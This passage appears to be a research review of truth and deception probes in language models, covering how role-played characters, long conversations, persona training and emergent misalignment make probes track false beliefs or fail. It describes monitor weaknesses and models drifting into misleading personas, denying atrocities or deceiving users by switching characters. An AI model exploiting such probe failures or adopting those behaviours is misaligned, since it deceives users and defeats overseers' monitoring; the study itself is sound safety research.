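| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Likelihood misled only some of the probes, and both truth probes were nearly perfect. But the quiz states the correct answer in every round, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the reply matches that answer, which requires no knowledge of prime numbers.

Nora's belief also affected some probes but not others. Four of the nine almost always ranked the right product higher, scoring at least 0.99. Another four did so most of the time, with scores between 0.62 and 0.79. Only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe consistently ranked the product she believed was right higher. Its makers had reversed its direction after earlier tests, and its scores are erratic throughout.

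Both truth probes' scores on this test varied widely between models. The chat-adapted truth probe scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The plain version scored 0.621, 0.906 and 0.001. The experimenters used the same statements, labels and rule for choosing a layer in each case. So, as aliasing predicts, training a probe on true and false statements does not determine whether it will track the truth or a character's false beliefs.

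A probe could score 0.000 without reading Nora's belief. She explicitly accepts 13 and rejects 42 in the prompt, so the probe could be detecting only whether the reply matches the number she accepts. Farquhar and colleagues gave the same warning about their character Alice.

On Llama, compliance misled eight of the nine probes, which scored below 0.4. The exception was again the reversed one. Oddly, truth probes trained on statements about cities and Spanish words tended to score a wrong sum in the required brackets above a correct sum that broke the formatting rule. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that because developers train chat models to be honest, the network may represent a false statement as a kind of disobedience. A probe trained on true and false statements could then pick up a signal for whether a reply breaks the rules.

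The effect was less general on the other models. On Gemma 3, the follow-up probe scored 0.625 and the DolusChat probe scored 0.989. On Gemma 4, five of the nine probes scored above 0.5, but two of those were close to chance.

### A failure the tests do not explain

Obedience does not seem to be the main reason that probes follow a character's beliefs, because the probes that did worst on the brackets did not also do worst on the conspiracy theorist. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score on Llama, 0.032, but the highest score of any earlier probe under the shared-persona prefill, 0.901. The chat-adapted truth probe shows the same pattern, with scores of 0.105 and 0.885. Breaking a formatting rule and speaking out of character may be quite different events inside the network.

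The follow-up probe on Gemma 4 is a clearer counterexample. It scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but it scored 0.171 under the shared-persona prefill. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that they have not found all the confounders.

Those last two scores allow a further inference, because the character's false answers are the same in both tests. The probe ranked them below the assistant's true answers every time, but usually above true answers placed in the character's mouth. From most honest to least, the order was roughly:

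1. the assistant telling the truth
2. the character stating his error
3. the character stating the truth

The probe's scores fit neither the default belief alone nor the character's belief alone. If it read only the default belief, it would have scored both true answers above the false one. If it read only the character's belief, it would have scored his sincere error about as highly as the assistant's true answer.

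The question the probe relies on may explain part of the order. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real might well answer "yes" when asked whether he lied, because he said something he does not believe. That would account for the last two places, but not for why his sincere error still scores below the assistant's truth, unless the probe also treats the persona prompt itself as a sign of dishonesty. Nora's test might have missed such an effect because her belief is a single sentence about arithmetic, while a conspiracy theorist has a whole outlook that appears many times in the network's training data.

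### Training on disobedient truths

Von Klinski and colleagues then tried to remove the confounders from the training data. Their probe is an ordinary logistic regression that reads the marker at the end of the model's turn. A third of its training examples are plain statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, a third are negated versions of these, and a third are questions they call "forced-opposite".

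In one of these, the system prompt tells the model to "always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The experimenters prefill "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and label "Yes" as the honest answer because it is correct. The model gives "No", the obedient but wrong answer, over 99% of the probability shared between the two.

The toy model of aliasing, where the score was αt + βa, shows why this should help. In the forced-opposite examples, the prescribed answer a is the opposite of the truth t, so the probe can fit them only if α is larger than β, meaning that it gives more weight to the truth than to the prescribed answer.

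Jayabahu's mixed probe relied on the same principle but needed a model that lied, whereas here the experimenters write both answers themselves. The labels are still essential, because labelling the obedient answer as honest would have trained the probe to detect instruction-following instead.

On Llama, the new probe scored 0.980 on-policy and 0.976 under the shared-persona prefill. For the Ptolemaic astronomer, it scored 0.998 under the prefill, so it almost always ranked modern astronomy above his own. It also scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests, which Von Klinski and colleagues call unsurprising because they designed the training data with those confounders in mind. The result on the characters is better evidence, since the training data included no characters or sincere false beliefs.

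Most of the gain on the characters with Llama came from reading the end-of-turn marker instead of the statement's last token. The researchers changed one thing at a time, starting from the plain truth probe, which scored 0.607 under the shared-persona prefill. Reading the end-of-turn marker raised the score to 0.898. Putting the statements in chat format barely changed it, to 0.885, and adding the forced-opposite questions brought it to about 0.976. Those questions helped far more on the compliance test, where they raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

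These questions seem to matter more on the Gemma models. Under the shared-persona prefill, the chat-adapted truth probe scored 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4, while the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988. The two probes share most of their training data and differ mainly in these questions. The DolusChat probe did better than the new probe on Gemma 3, scoring 0.934, but only the new probe scored at least 0.900 on every model in both tests.

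On every model and in both tests, the new probe scored lowest on a fictional character. Under the shared-persona prefill on Llama, the Harry Potter wizard scored 0.892 and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation 0.894, while no other character scored below 0.975. On Gemma 3, the wizard scored 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these worlds so fully and consistently that the network's facts about them have become entangled with its facts about the real world.

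The questions may also contribute. The wizard is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal, and the Federation citizen is asked whether people have founded a colony in another star system. Readers of the books or viewers of the series would answer "yes" without being wrong, because they would assume the question was about the story. A medieval physician who recommends bleeding a feverish patient, by contrast, is talking about the real world. Not every fictional character was difficult, though. A Nazi governor of New York in 1962 scored 0.997 on Llama.

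All of these characters come from a one-line system prompt and speak for a single turn. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that models often drift into a harmful persona over a long conversation, which they did not test. They also tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and they expect their probe has confounders they have not found.

### Does a role-played falsehood count as a lie?

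Von Klinski and colleagues judge lies by what the default assistant believes, which may differ from what the network believes, so they count the character's answer as the dishonest one in every score above. Many philosophers would not call that answer a lie.

The researchers say that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false, and they attribute this definition to the philosopher Don Fallis. Fallis's own definition, in *What is Lying?* (2009), also requires the speaker to believe that a norm against saying false things is in effect. That norm does not usually apply on a stage, so an actor who plays a flat-earther is not lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reaches the same conclusion from the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the falsehood.

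The objection also applies to language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a model has any intent to deceive when it plays a deceptive character. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who assures the President that a facility is secure. Between lines of dialogue, the model describes the agent's posture and expression, as a novelist would. When the researchers told Gemini after such scenarios that it could stop role-playing, it almost always described itself as Gemini again.

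Smith and colleagues also found that when the system prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. They conclude that some prompts may change what a model believes about itself. If a persona prompt likewise changes what the model believes about the Moon landing, the conspiracy theorist is sincerely mistaken rather than lying or acting, and the label "lie" is wrong for a different reason.

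Shanahan and colleagues would reject the question if it is meant literally. On their view, a chatbot can neither deceive deliberately nor state a falsehood in good faith, because it only plays roles, with no agent behind them. But they accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play affects the real world.

Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition on similar grounds. A user who hears that the Moon landing was faked gets the same false information whether the model is deceiving, performing or mistaken. This is a good reason for a monitor to flag the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is a lie.

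Anthropic's post on the Persona Selection Model gives another reason not to judge honesty by the active character alone. In its example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to do this by switching from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial is sincere, so no character lies, but the user is still misled. The default-belief standard might miss this case too, because the default assistant would consistently give the same denial.

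The defence that the model is only acting also depends on the user knowing that it is. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models exempts "performative" assertions from its honesty rules, which it defines as those that both speakers know are not first-person views. A user who asks the model to play a conspiracy theorist knows this. But in von Klinski and colleagues' dataset, the character comes from the system prompt. In a commercial product, the company deploying the model usually writes that prompt, and the user may never see it. Anthropic allows such companies to give Claude a persona, but not to have it provide false information that could deceive the user.

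The choice of definition determines which results count as errors. By the default-belief standard, a probe is correct when it flags every mistaken character in a novel the user requested, but researchers who want to detect deception treat those flags as false alarms. A truth probe cannot distinguish the flags that matter, because it scores the statement and not whether the user knows that a character is speaking.

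## Can a role taken on during a conversation reverse what a probe reads?

Over a long conversation, a model can gradually take on a role that nobody assigned to it, and a truth probe's scores can reverse as this happens. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B. After a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, their probe ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, although it still classified basic science correctly.

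They interpret the reversal as role-play rather than a change of belief. Their experiments are good evidence against a lasting change, but don't show whether the network still represents the correct answer while it plays the role.

### Scoring both answers

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They filtered the results by hand. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), concern the conversation's subject.

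The model gets each question twice at the end of the same conversation, once with "Yes" prefilled as the reply and once with "No". The probe reads the activations at that one-word answer, so it also scores the answer the model would not have given. The probe is a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions and tested on the other 10%.

The results are reported as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

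Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −3 on the question about sound, adding 5 to the margin. On the qualia question, where "No" counts as factual, it scores "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −2, adding 3 for a total margin of 8. If a conversation changes the qualia scores to −1 and 1.5, that question contributes −2.5 and the margin falls to 2.5. The margin is still positive even though the qualia question has reversed, so generic and topic questions need separate margins.

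The questions are balanced between "Yes" and "No", so a probe that simply scored the word "Yes" higher would have a margin of 0, because its gains on half of the questions would cancel its losses on the rest.

### Opposite day

In the first experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe on questions with no earlier conversation, then placed a short scripted exchange before the held-out questions. In the script, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model replies that it is not opposite day and that it will not give opposite answers, which under the game's rules presumably means it agrees. Two sample answers follow: the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica, and the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

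The probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers before the exchange. The announcement and the reply weakened the separation, and the sample answers reversed it. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both kinds of probe also reversed on another model, Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

This is another case of aliasing. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned which behaviour the model treats as correct. Post-training normally makes that the factual answer, but on opposite day it is the false one. They therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, using the facts as labels for both. Von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite questions serve the same purpose.

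### Consciousness and chakras

The experimenters tested the more robust probe on two long conversations. One was part of a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the power of chakras, which some Indian religious traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had produced neither, but the experimenters changed the names and replayed both as if it had.

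After each conversation, the margin on generic questions was about the same as at the start, but the margin on topic questions had become negative. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
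| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The probe kept favouring the truth when Gemma kept answering correctly, but favoured the conversation's claims when Gemma adopted them. Gemma also made more mistakes about its own identity after the chakras conversation, as one might expect of a character that claims to be a god.

The naive probe and the probe trained on opposite day gave similar results on both conversations, so the signal that reverses in these conversations is probably not the one that reverses on opposite day.

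Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified held-out generic questions in these same conversations, which could have inflated its accuracy on generic questions. But the reversal on topic questions does not depend on that choice. It appeared as soon as the probe could classify general facts at all, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted through the later layers.

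The experimenters repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. The probe's readings on the topic questions reversed again, so replaying somebody else's words was not the cause either.

Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, was less robust. Of 100 runs, 70 classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly at the start. After a long conversation, many of those 70 scored below chance even on general facts.

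The 12-billion-weight Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. Small models may be less likely to adopt a role, or they may just make less use of a long conversation. Results from Qwen3 14B could not settle this, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation began.

### Changing sides

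To test whether a conversation gradually persuades the model, Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma process, turn by turn, a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin on the consciousness questions rose and fell with the side Gemma was playing. Gradual persuasion should not make the scores swing back whenever the speaker changes.

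They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the scripted response criticises them as misleading. This moved the topic margin substantially back towards the correct answers, but not above zero. It also unexpectedly reduced the margin on generic questions, perhaps because a character that has just admitted to a series of errors is less sure of its next answer. Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

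Fiction had a weaker effect. In two further scripts, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares the tested model's name, changed them more, but much less than the conversations did. So false or fanciful text in the context is not enough to cause a full reversal. Whether the model has made the claims in its own voice seems to matter. This is only a loose comparison, because the stories and conversations differ in content as well as framing.

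### Steering after a conversation

The main probes read an answer that is already in the text, so they can't show what made the model choose it. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the factual answer was "Yes". With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to everything. Adding it after the consciousness conversation still made "Yes" more likely, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely.

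An intervention that passes its tests in one long conversation may therefore backfire in another. The result does not show that the probes' own directions control the model's answers, because those directions come from a different token.

### Does the conversation count as evidence?

There is a less dramatic explanation for the reversals. A reader who is told that December falls in summer in New York might answer questions about New York accordingly, without playing anyone. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how far truth probes respond to such premises. They distinguish three things that a probe's score for a statement might reflect:

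- A prior belief ignores the surrounding text.
- A conditional belief takes the text at its word.
- A marginal belief weighs the premise by the network's own view of it, so it makes no difference whether the text affirms the premise or denies it.

In one experiment, school science statements came after premises that the text called either "correct" or "incorrect". The probe was a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, trained on statements without premises. Statements that followed from their premise scored 0.75 on average when the text affirmed the premise and 0.61 when it denied it. Statements that the premise contradicted scored 0.25 and 0.39, respectively. If the probe had read a marginal belief, meaning one that does not depend on context, the scores would not have changed with the wording.

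The probes also did not measure a prior belief. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance and was unaffected by the premise. The results best fit a conditional belief, but imperfectly, because denying a premise sometimes raised the score of the statement it supported.

The probe also reacted to irrelevant text. A premise with its letters replaced at random moved the scores 0.89 times as much as the real premise, and an unrelated premise 0.85 times as much. Training the probe on statements with premises lowered these figures to 0.43 and 0.56. Schouten and colleagues conclude that scores this incoherent do not justify attributing beliefs to a model.

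Their intervention suggests how one claim in a conversation might affect the next. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the vectors of an affirmed premise toward the false end of the truth direction, then scored the following statement along that direction. Statements that followed from the premise scored up to about ten percentage points lower, and statements that contradicted it scored higher. The position of earlier claims on this direction therefore affects the position of later ones. If a character's claims about chakras are placed on the "true" side, later claims that agree with them may be placed there too. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Gemma.

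Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the geometry of such changes in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. For each statement, they subtracted the activations before a false completion from those before a true one. Call the resulting vector v₀ without a context document and v₁ with one. They computed

θ = arccos[(v₀·v₁) / (|v₀||v₁|)] and r = |v₁|² / |v₀|²

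The angle θ shows how far the context has turned the vector, and r shows whether it has pushed true and false further apart. Both affect a frozen probe. If the probe's direction is v₀, the gap it measures between the true and false completions changes from |v₀|² to

v₀·v₁ = |v₀||v₁| cos θ

which is negative once θ exceeds 90 degrees. If a context doubled the length of the vector and turned it by 120 degrees, the gap would become −|v₀|². The frozen probe would be exactly reversed even though true and false were twice as far apart as before.

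Adarsh and colleagues found that the two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest together in middle ones, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. The angle then stayed level or grew. Documents that contradicted what the models had learned turned the vector further than documents that agreed with it, and in three of the four models the angle kept growing in late layers. In Llama's final layer, contradictory documents turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than several kinds of random or irrelevant text. Context usually increased the separation too, and the average r in Llama's final layer was 1.20 for contradictory documents and 1.34 for agreeing ones.

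These angles may partly reflect the prompt's instructions rather than truth. The prompt told the model either to support or to refute the statement, and for any given statement, the same instruction always yields the true completion. The vector therefore mixes truth with the instruction, and the context could be rotating either part.

The idea that the model treats the conversation as evidence explains much of what happened to Gemma. A conversation about chakras is not evidence about whether sound crosses a vacuum, and appearing in a story doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. The idea explains the two-sided argument less well, because every claim stays in the context after the other side takes over. The scores could swing as they did only if the latest speaker's claims counted for far more than everything before them. In that case, treating the text as evidence is hard to distinguish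 from adopting the speaker's point of view.

### Role-play or replacement?

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the role-play reading, in which the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing while its knowledge stays the same. Shanahan, who had proposed the role-play account of chatbots, is a co-author. The swings in the argument and the partial recovery after the self-criticism both support this reading over the idea that the model was permanently persuaded. The weights also don't change during a conversation, so whatever they store about chakras is still available in the next one.

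All of this is also consistent with a rival interpretation, in which the character's answer replaces the network's own, while the role lasts, at the place where the probe reads. The difference matters to anyone using a truth probe as a monitor, because a better probe could find the network's answer only if it survives somewhere in the activations.

Most of the controls do not separate these readings. A probe that read only the character's answer would also swing during the argument, and it would hold steady on general facts because the character gets 95% of them right. The generic questions do show that the conversation had not simply broken the probe.

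The opposite-day training is more relevant to the choice because it rules out a probe that follows whatever answer the prompt calls for. But it protects against only one explicit kind of inversion, and von Klinski and colleagues showed with their follow-up probe that a probe can pass such tests and still favour a character's errors.

Retraining the probe after the chakras conversation would do little to show whether it reads the correct answer or the character's. Gemma got every chakra question wrong, so the two answers are always opposites, and a direction that fits one would fit the other with its sign reversed. A better test would be a mixed probe like Jayabahu's, trained on topic questions from before and after the conversation and tested on new ones. Lampinen and colleagues did not report such a probe.

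*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B when it answered honestly and when it lied on instruction. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in late layers. The same thing happened when a prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The directions also rotated apart when a model played a salesperson with a reason to exaggerate. On this account, the network first recalls the fact and then transforms it.

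If playing the chakras character worked like this, the probe should still favour the correct answers in some middle layers. In Gemma it did not, since the reversal was present from the first layers where the probe worked. That favours replacement, though not decisively, because the network had already processed the whole question before it reached the "Yes" or "No" that the probe reads, and it might have recalled the fact while doing so.

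Yang and colleagues also found that a reversal need not involve belief. When they asked the model where an object was from another person's point of view, its left–right direction rotated in late layers, as the truth direction had. A network can evidently reverse a representation to answer from someone else's perspective.

In one experiment, a probe's score did not depend only on the model's current answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then froze it. On 80 questions, the model answered wrongly, was asked to repeat itself, and answered wrongly again. The score rose on 79 of them. It also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models.

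Part of the disagreement is over the word "belief". *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in what a model states or does after reading more context. By that definition, Gemma's beliefs about chakras changed, whatever the probe read. Lampinen and colleagues mean something deeper that stays the same when the role changes, but their probe does not measure it independently.

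Some of the consciousness questions have no agreed true answer. The dataset counts a denial of qualia as factual, and Gemma usually gives that answer at the start. But philosophers disagree about how one would establish it, and developers may have trained the assistant to say it. A reversal on such a question therefore shows that the probe's reading has moved away from the default assistant's answer, but not necessarily from the truth. The word "you" may also have come to refer to a character who is conscious in the story, rather than to the model. The chakras conversation is better evidence, and Lampinen and colleagues included it partly because its questions are less ambiguous.

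Two conversations are a small sample, and role-play does not always reverse a probe's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting models to speak as historical figures left truth scores largely unchanged.

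## When does playing a character change what the network represents as true?

Prompting a model to play a historical figure, or fine-tuning it on that figure's dialogue, barely moves the figure's mistaken beliefs towards "true" on a truth probe. More intensive character training seems to move them further. Sturgeon and colleagues found their largest shifts after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which involves no historical character. The size of these differences depends heavily on the choice of probe and scale.

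### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical figures because it is hard to say what an invented character such as Voldemort takes to be true. Darwin's errors are easier to establish, and the model knows the modern answers. Their 15 personas include Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides, Richard Nixon and some unnamed types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Aristotle is not among them. For each persona, another model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. The four that matter most are these, with examples for Darwin:

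| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false claim, which cover the same topics. If the model has realised the role, only the first kind should score higher.

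The model took on each character in one of four ways:

- A system prompt describes the person's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Darwin's prompt rules out any knowledge of DNA.
- An in-context biography is a series of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life. It never names the person, so the model has to work out who is speaking.
- Dialogue fine-tuning uses the 300 in-character replies mentioned earlier. The questions are general ones, such as whether people can truly change, and are the same for every persona.
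- Open Character Training, a method by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, starts from a written description of a character's traits. The model learns to prefer replies that fit the description, then trains on its own in-character reflections and conversations.

A judge model found that Llama 3.3 70B spoke as the historical figure in 100% of replies under the system prompt and 98% after dialogue fine-tuning, so a failure to speak as the character can't explain small probe shifts in those two cases. With all 32 biographical facts, it did so in only 50% of replies, because it usually identified the famous people and missed the obscure ones.

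### Lift and protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues report two measures that are easy to confuse. The first is the calibrated lift. It places a statement's raw probe score s on a scale set by ordinary statements:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

F and T are the model's average scores for ordinary false and true statements, and they set the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier. The lift is the change in z when the model takes on a character or is trained.

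The second measure is the protection gap, which compares how far the two kinds of false claim move:

gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

Δ is the change in the average score. The gap can be large even when no false claim has moved towards "true", as the raw scores from layer 30 of Llama show:

| Change in raw score | System prompt | Dialogue fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 |
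| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Neutral truths | −2.38 | −2.55 |

Every score fell after dialogue fine-tuning. The gap was −0.07 − (−1.67) = +1.60, even though the score for claims like the aether fell slightly, because the character kept these claims from falling as far as the others. Neutral truths fell furthest, so the general fall can't mean that the model had come to doubt whatever Darwin doubted.

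These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a measurement of belief. The probe was trained on plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 of Llama it ranked ordinary statements in chat format no better than chance. At layer 56 its AUROC in that format was 0.92, so results from that layer deserve more weight.

At layer 56, the gap was +0.93 for dialogue fine-tuning, +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.56 for Open Character Training and +0.46 for the biography. Yet the calibrated lift from dialogue fine-tuning was only about +0.05, partly because the gap also counts the fall in era-false claims and partly because the two measures use different units. With the original probe, the gap for Open Character Training is +0.56 in raw units and about +0.04 on the calibrated scale. If those two figures are comparable, one calibrated unit equals about 14 raw units, and a gap of +0.93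 becomes roughly +0.07. Dialogue fine-tuning therefore moved the representation of claims such as the aether's existence only a small fraction of the way from false to true.

The gap was positive for all 15 personas under the system prompt and dialogue fine-tuning, so the effect, though small, is consistent. It is less clear that the effect depends on who the character is. At layer 30 of Llama, giving the model biographical facts about the wrong people produced a gap of +0.67, compared with +0.88 for facts about the right person. On Qwen 3 8B, however, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

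Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what the character would endorse. They trained a second probe to tell claims the character's era believed from claims it considered false. This probe was right 95% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The activations therefore distinguish a claim Darwin's era believed, such as the existence of the aether, from one it rejected, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, and the truth probe mostly ignores that difference. It is less clear what the second probe detects, because abandoned theories have their own vocabulary. A probe could respond to words like "aether" or "phlogiston" without detecting anything about Darwin's opinions.

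### Emergent misalignment moves other claims further

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to praise dictators. This is a useful comparison with role-play because the training data contains no instructions to play a character. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly studied models trained on bad medical advice, and scored 200 pairs of statements in each of 13 categories. One pair consists of the statement that the Nazi regime murdered about six million Jews and a denial of it. Other pairs concern conspiracy theories, crime, kindness or geography.

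On Llama 3.3 70B, the reported shifts run from +0.05 for dialogue fine-tuning to +0.28 for emergent misalignment, with Open Character Training in between. The figures do not all measure the same thing:

| Training | Shift | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue fine-tuning | +0.05 | Lift of era-believed claims |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | Protection gap on the calibrated scale, layer 30 |
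| Open Character Training | +0.201 | The same gap, layer 56 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Lift of falsehoods about historical atrocities, layer 56 |

The layer-56 figure for Open Character Training is the better comparison with emergent misalignment. In both, false claims are still much closer to typical falsehoods than to typical truths.

The +0.28 also covers only the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise for those responsible (+0.27). Conspiracy theories rose by 0.16 and the two factual control categories by 0.01. The average over all 13 categories is about +0.11. Some pairs have no clear factual answer, such as whether executing people without a fair trial is an efficient way to maintain order, so a change on those might reflect approval rather than belief. But whether an atrocity happened is a matter of fact, and atrocity denial rose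 most in all three model families tested.

The lift grew with more training. It was +0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad advice, +0.28 after 7,049, and +0.51 in a model that was trained on three harmful datasets and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. In the most heavily trained models, part of the lift was a general shift that also raised the control statements. Training a Qwen model on insecure code had a similar but smaller effect. It also led to fewer misaligned answers, 1.3% compared with 12.6% after training on bad medical advice.

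To test whether the character models had too little training, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's dialogue, using the same settings as for the medical advice. Scores for claims believed in her era rose by 0.17, while scores for atrocity falsehoods rose by 0.44 in the comparison model. The amount of training therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, although the Lovelace increase was well above the 0.05 from the original 300 replies. However, the comparison varies both the training data and the claims being scored. A more complete test would score the Lovelace model on atrocity denial and the comparison model on Victorian physics.

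Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview, while dialogue fine-tuning directs it to a character it already contains. The probe results also fit a change in the default assistant. The misaligned model speaks as this altered assistant without being asked to play a part, so a probe that reads the active persona's beliefs would show the same increase. On that reading, fine-tuning on medical advice has more effect than fine-tuning on Darwin's dialogue because it changes the default character.

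### When the truth direction rotates

Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, which affects frozen probes in the same way as a change of context. For instance, a 60-degree rotation would halve the difference a frozen probe measures between true and false statements, even if the network still represented the same statements as true.

At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.82 after dialogue fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training, and it was 0.58 in the misaligned model. Sturgeon and colleagues take the rotation under emergent misalignment as a hint that the training reshaped a worldview. But Open Character Training rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did and moved its false claims less. This suggests that rotation is a poor measure of changed belief, since a direction can turn without any statement moving from false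 to true.

Rotation does make the choice of probe important. For emergent misalignment, the conclusion is the same either way, since the frozen probe gives atrocity denial a lift of +0.48 and the refitted one +0.29. For Open Character Training, the protection gap at layer 56 varies widely:

- With the original probe and its original scale, it is about +0.04.
- With a probe refitted to each trained model, it is +0.201.
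- With the original direction but a scale recalculated for each trained model, it is +0.39.

The first and last of these use the same direction, so they differ only in scale. Ordinary truths and falsehoods must lie much closer together along the old direction after the training, which makes the same small difference larger relative to the distance between them. All three gaps are positive, and most of the refitted probe's gap remained after Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that distinguishes era-believed from era-false claims. There is good evidence for some movement, but the size of that movement is uncertain by a factor of ten.

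Which method has the larger gap also changes. With refitted probes, dialogue fine-tuning has a gap of −0.03 at layer 56, well below Open Character Training's. With the original probe, in raw units, dialogue fine-tuning has the larger gap.

A second result suggests that Open Character Training changes the network more deeply. After this training, refitted probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's period rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. The frozen probe did not confirm this, but the trained models also denied such truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Prompts, biographies and dialogue fine-tuning lowered the scores of these truths no more than those of truths the character would accept.

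### Does the model stand by what it says?

A probe score is only one sign of belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring "belief depth" by whether a model uses the belief in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the two behavioural criteria. After the model made a false claim, they either told it that many experts disagreed or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. On Llama, the dialogue-trained characters defended 14% of the claims believed in their era and reasoned consistently from 35% of them. Open Character Training raised the defence rate to 62%. The misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims, and an emergent-misalignment model reasoned consistently from 82% in a statement-by-statement analysis.

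When challenged about the aether, the dialogue-trained Darwin stayed in character but gave up the claim, replying that he was no physicist and should not have sounded so certain. He may have done so because his prompt describes him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, rather than because the model never believed the claim. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the dialogue-trained characters defended 65% of era-true claims but only 0.5% of era-false ones. Expertise may also play a part, since a naturalist has better reason to defend natural selection than a theory from physics.

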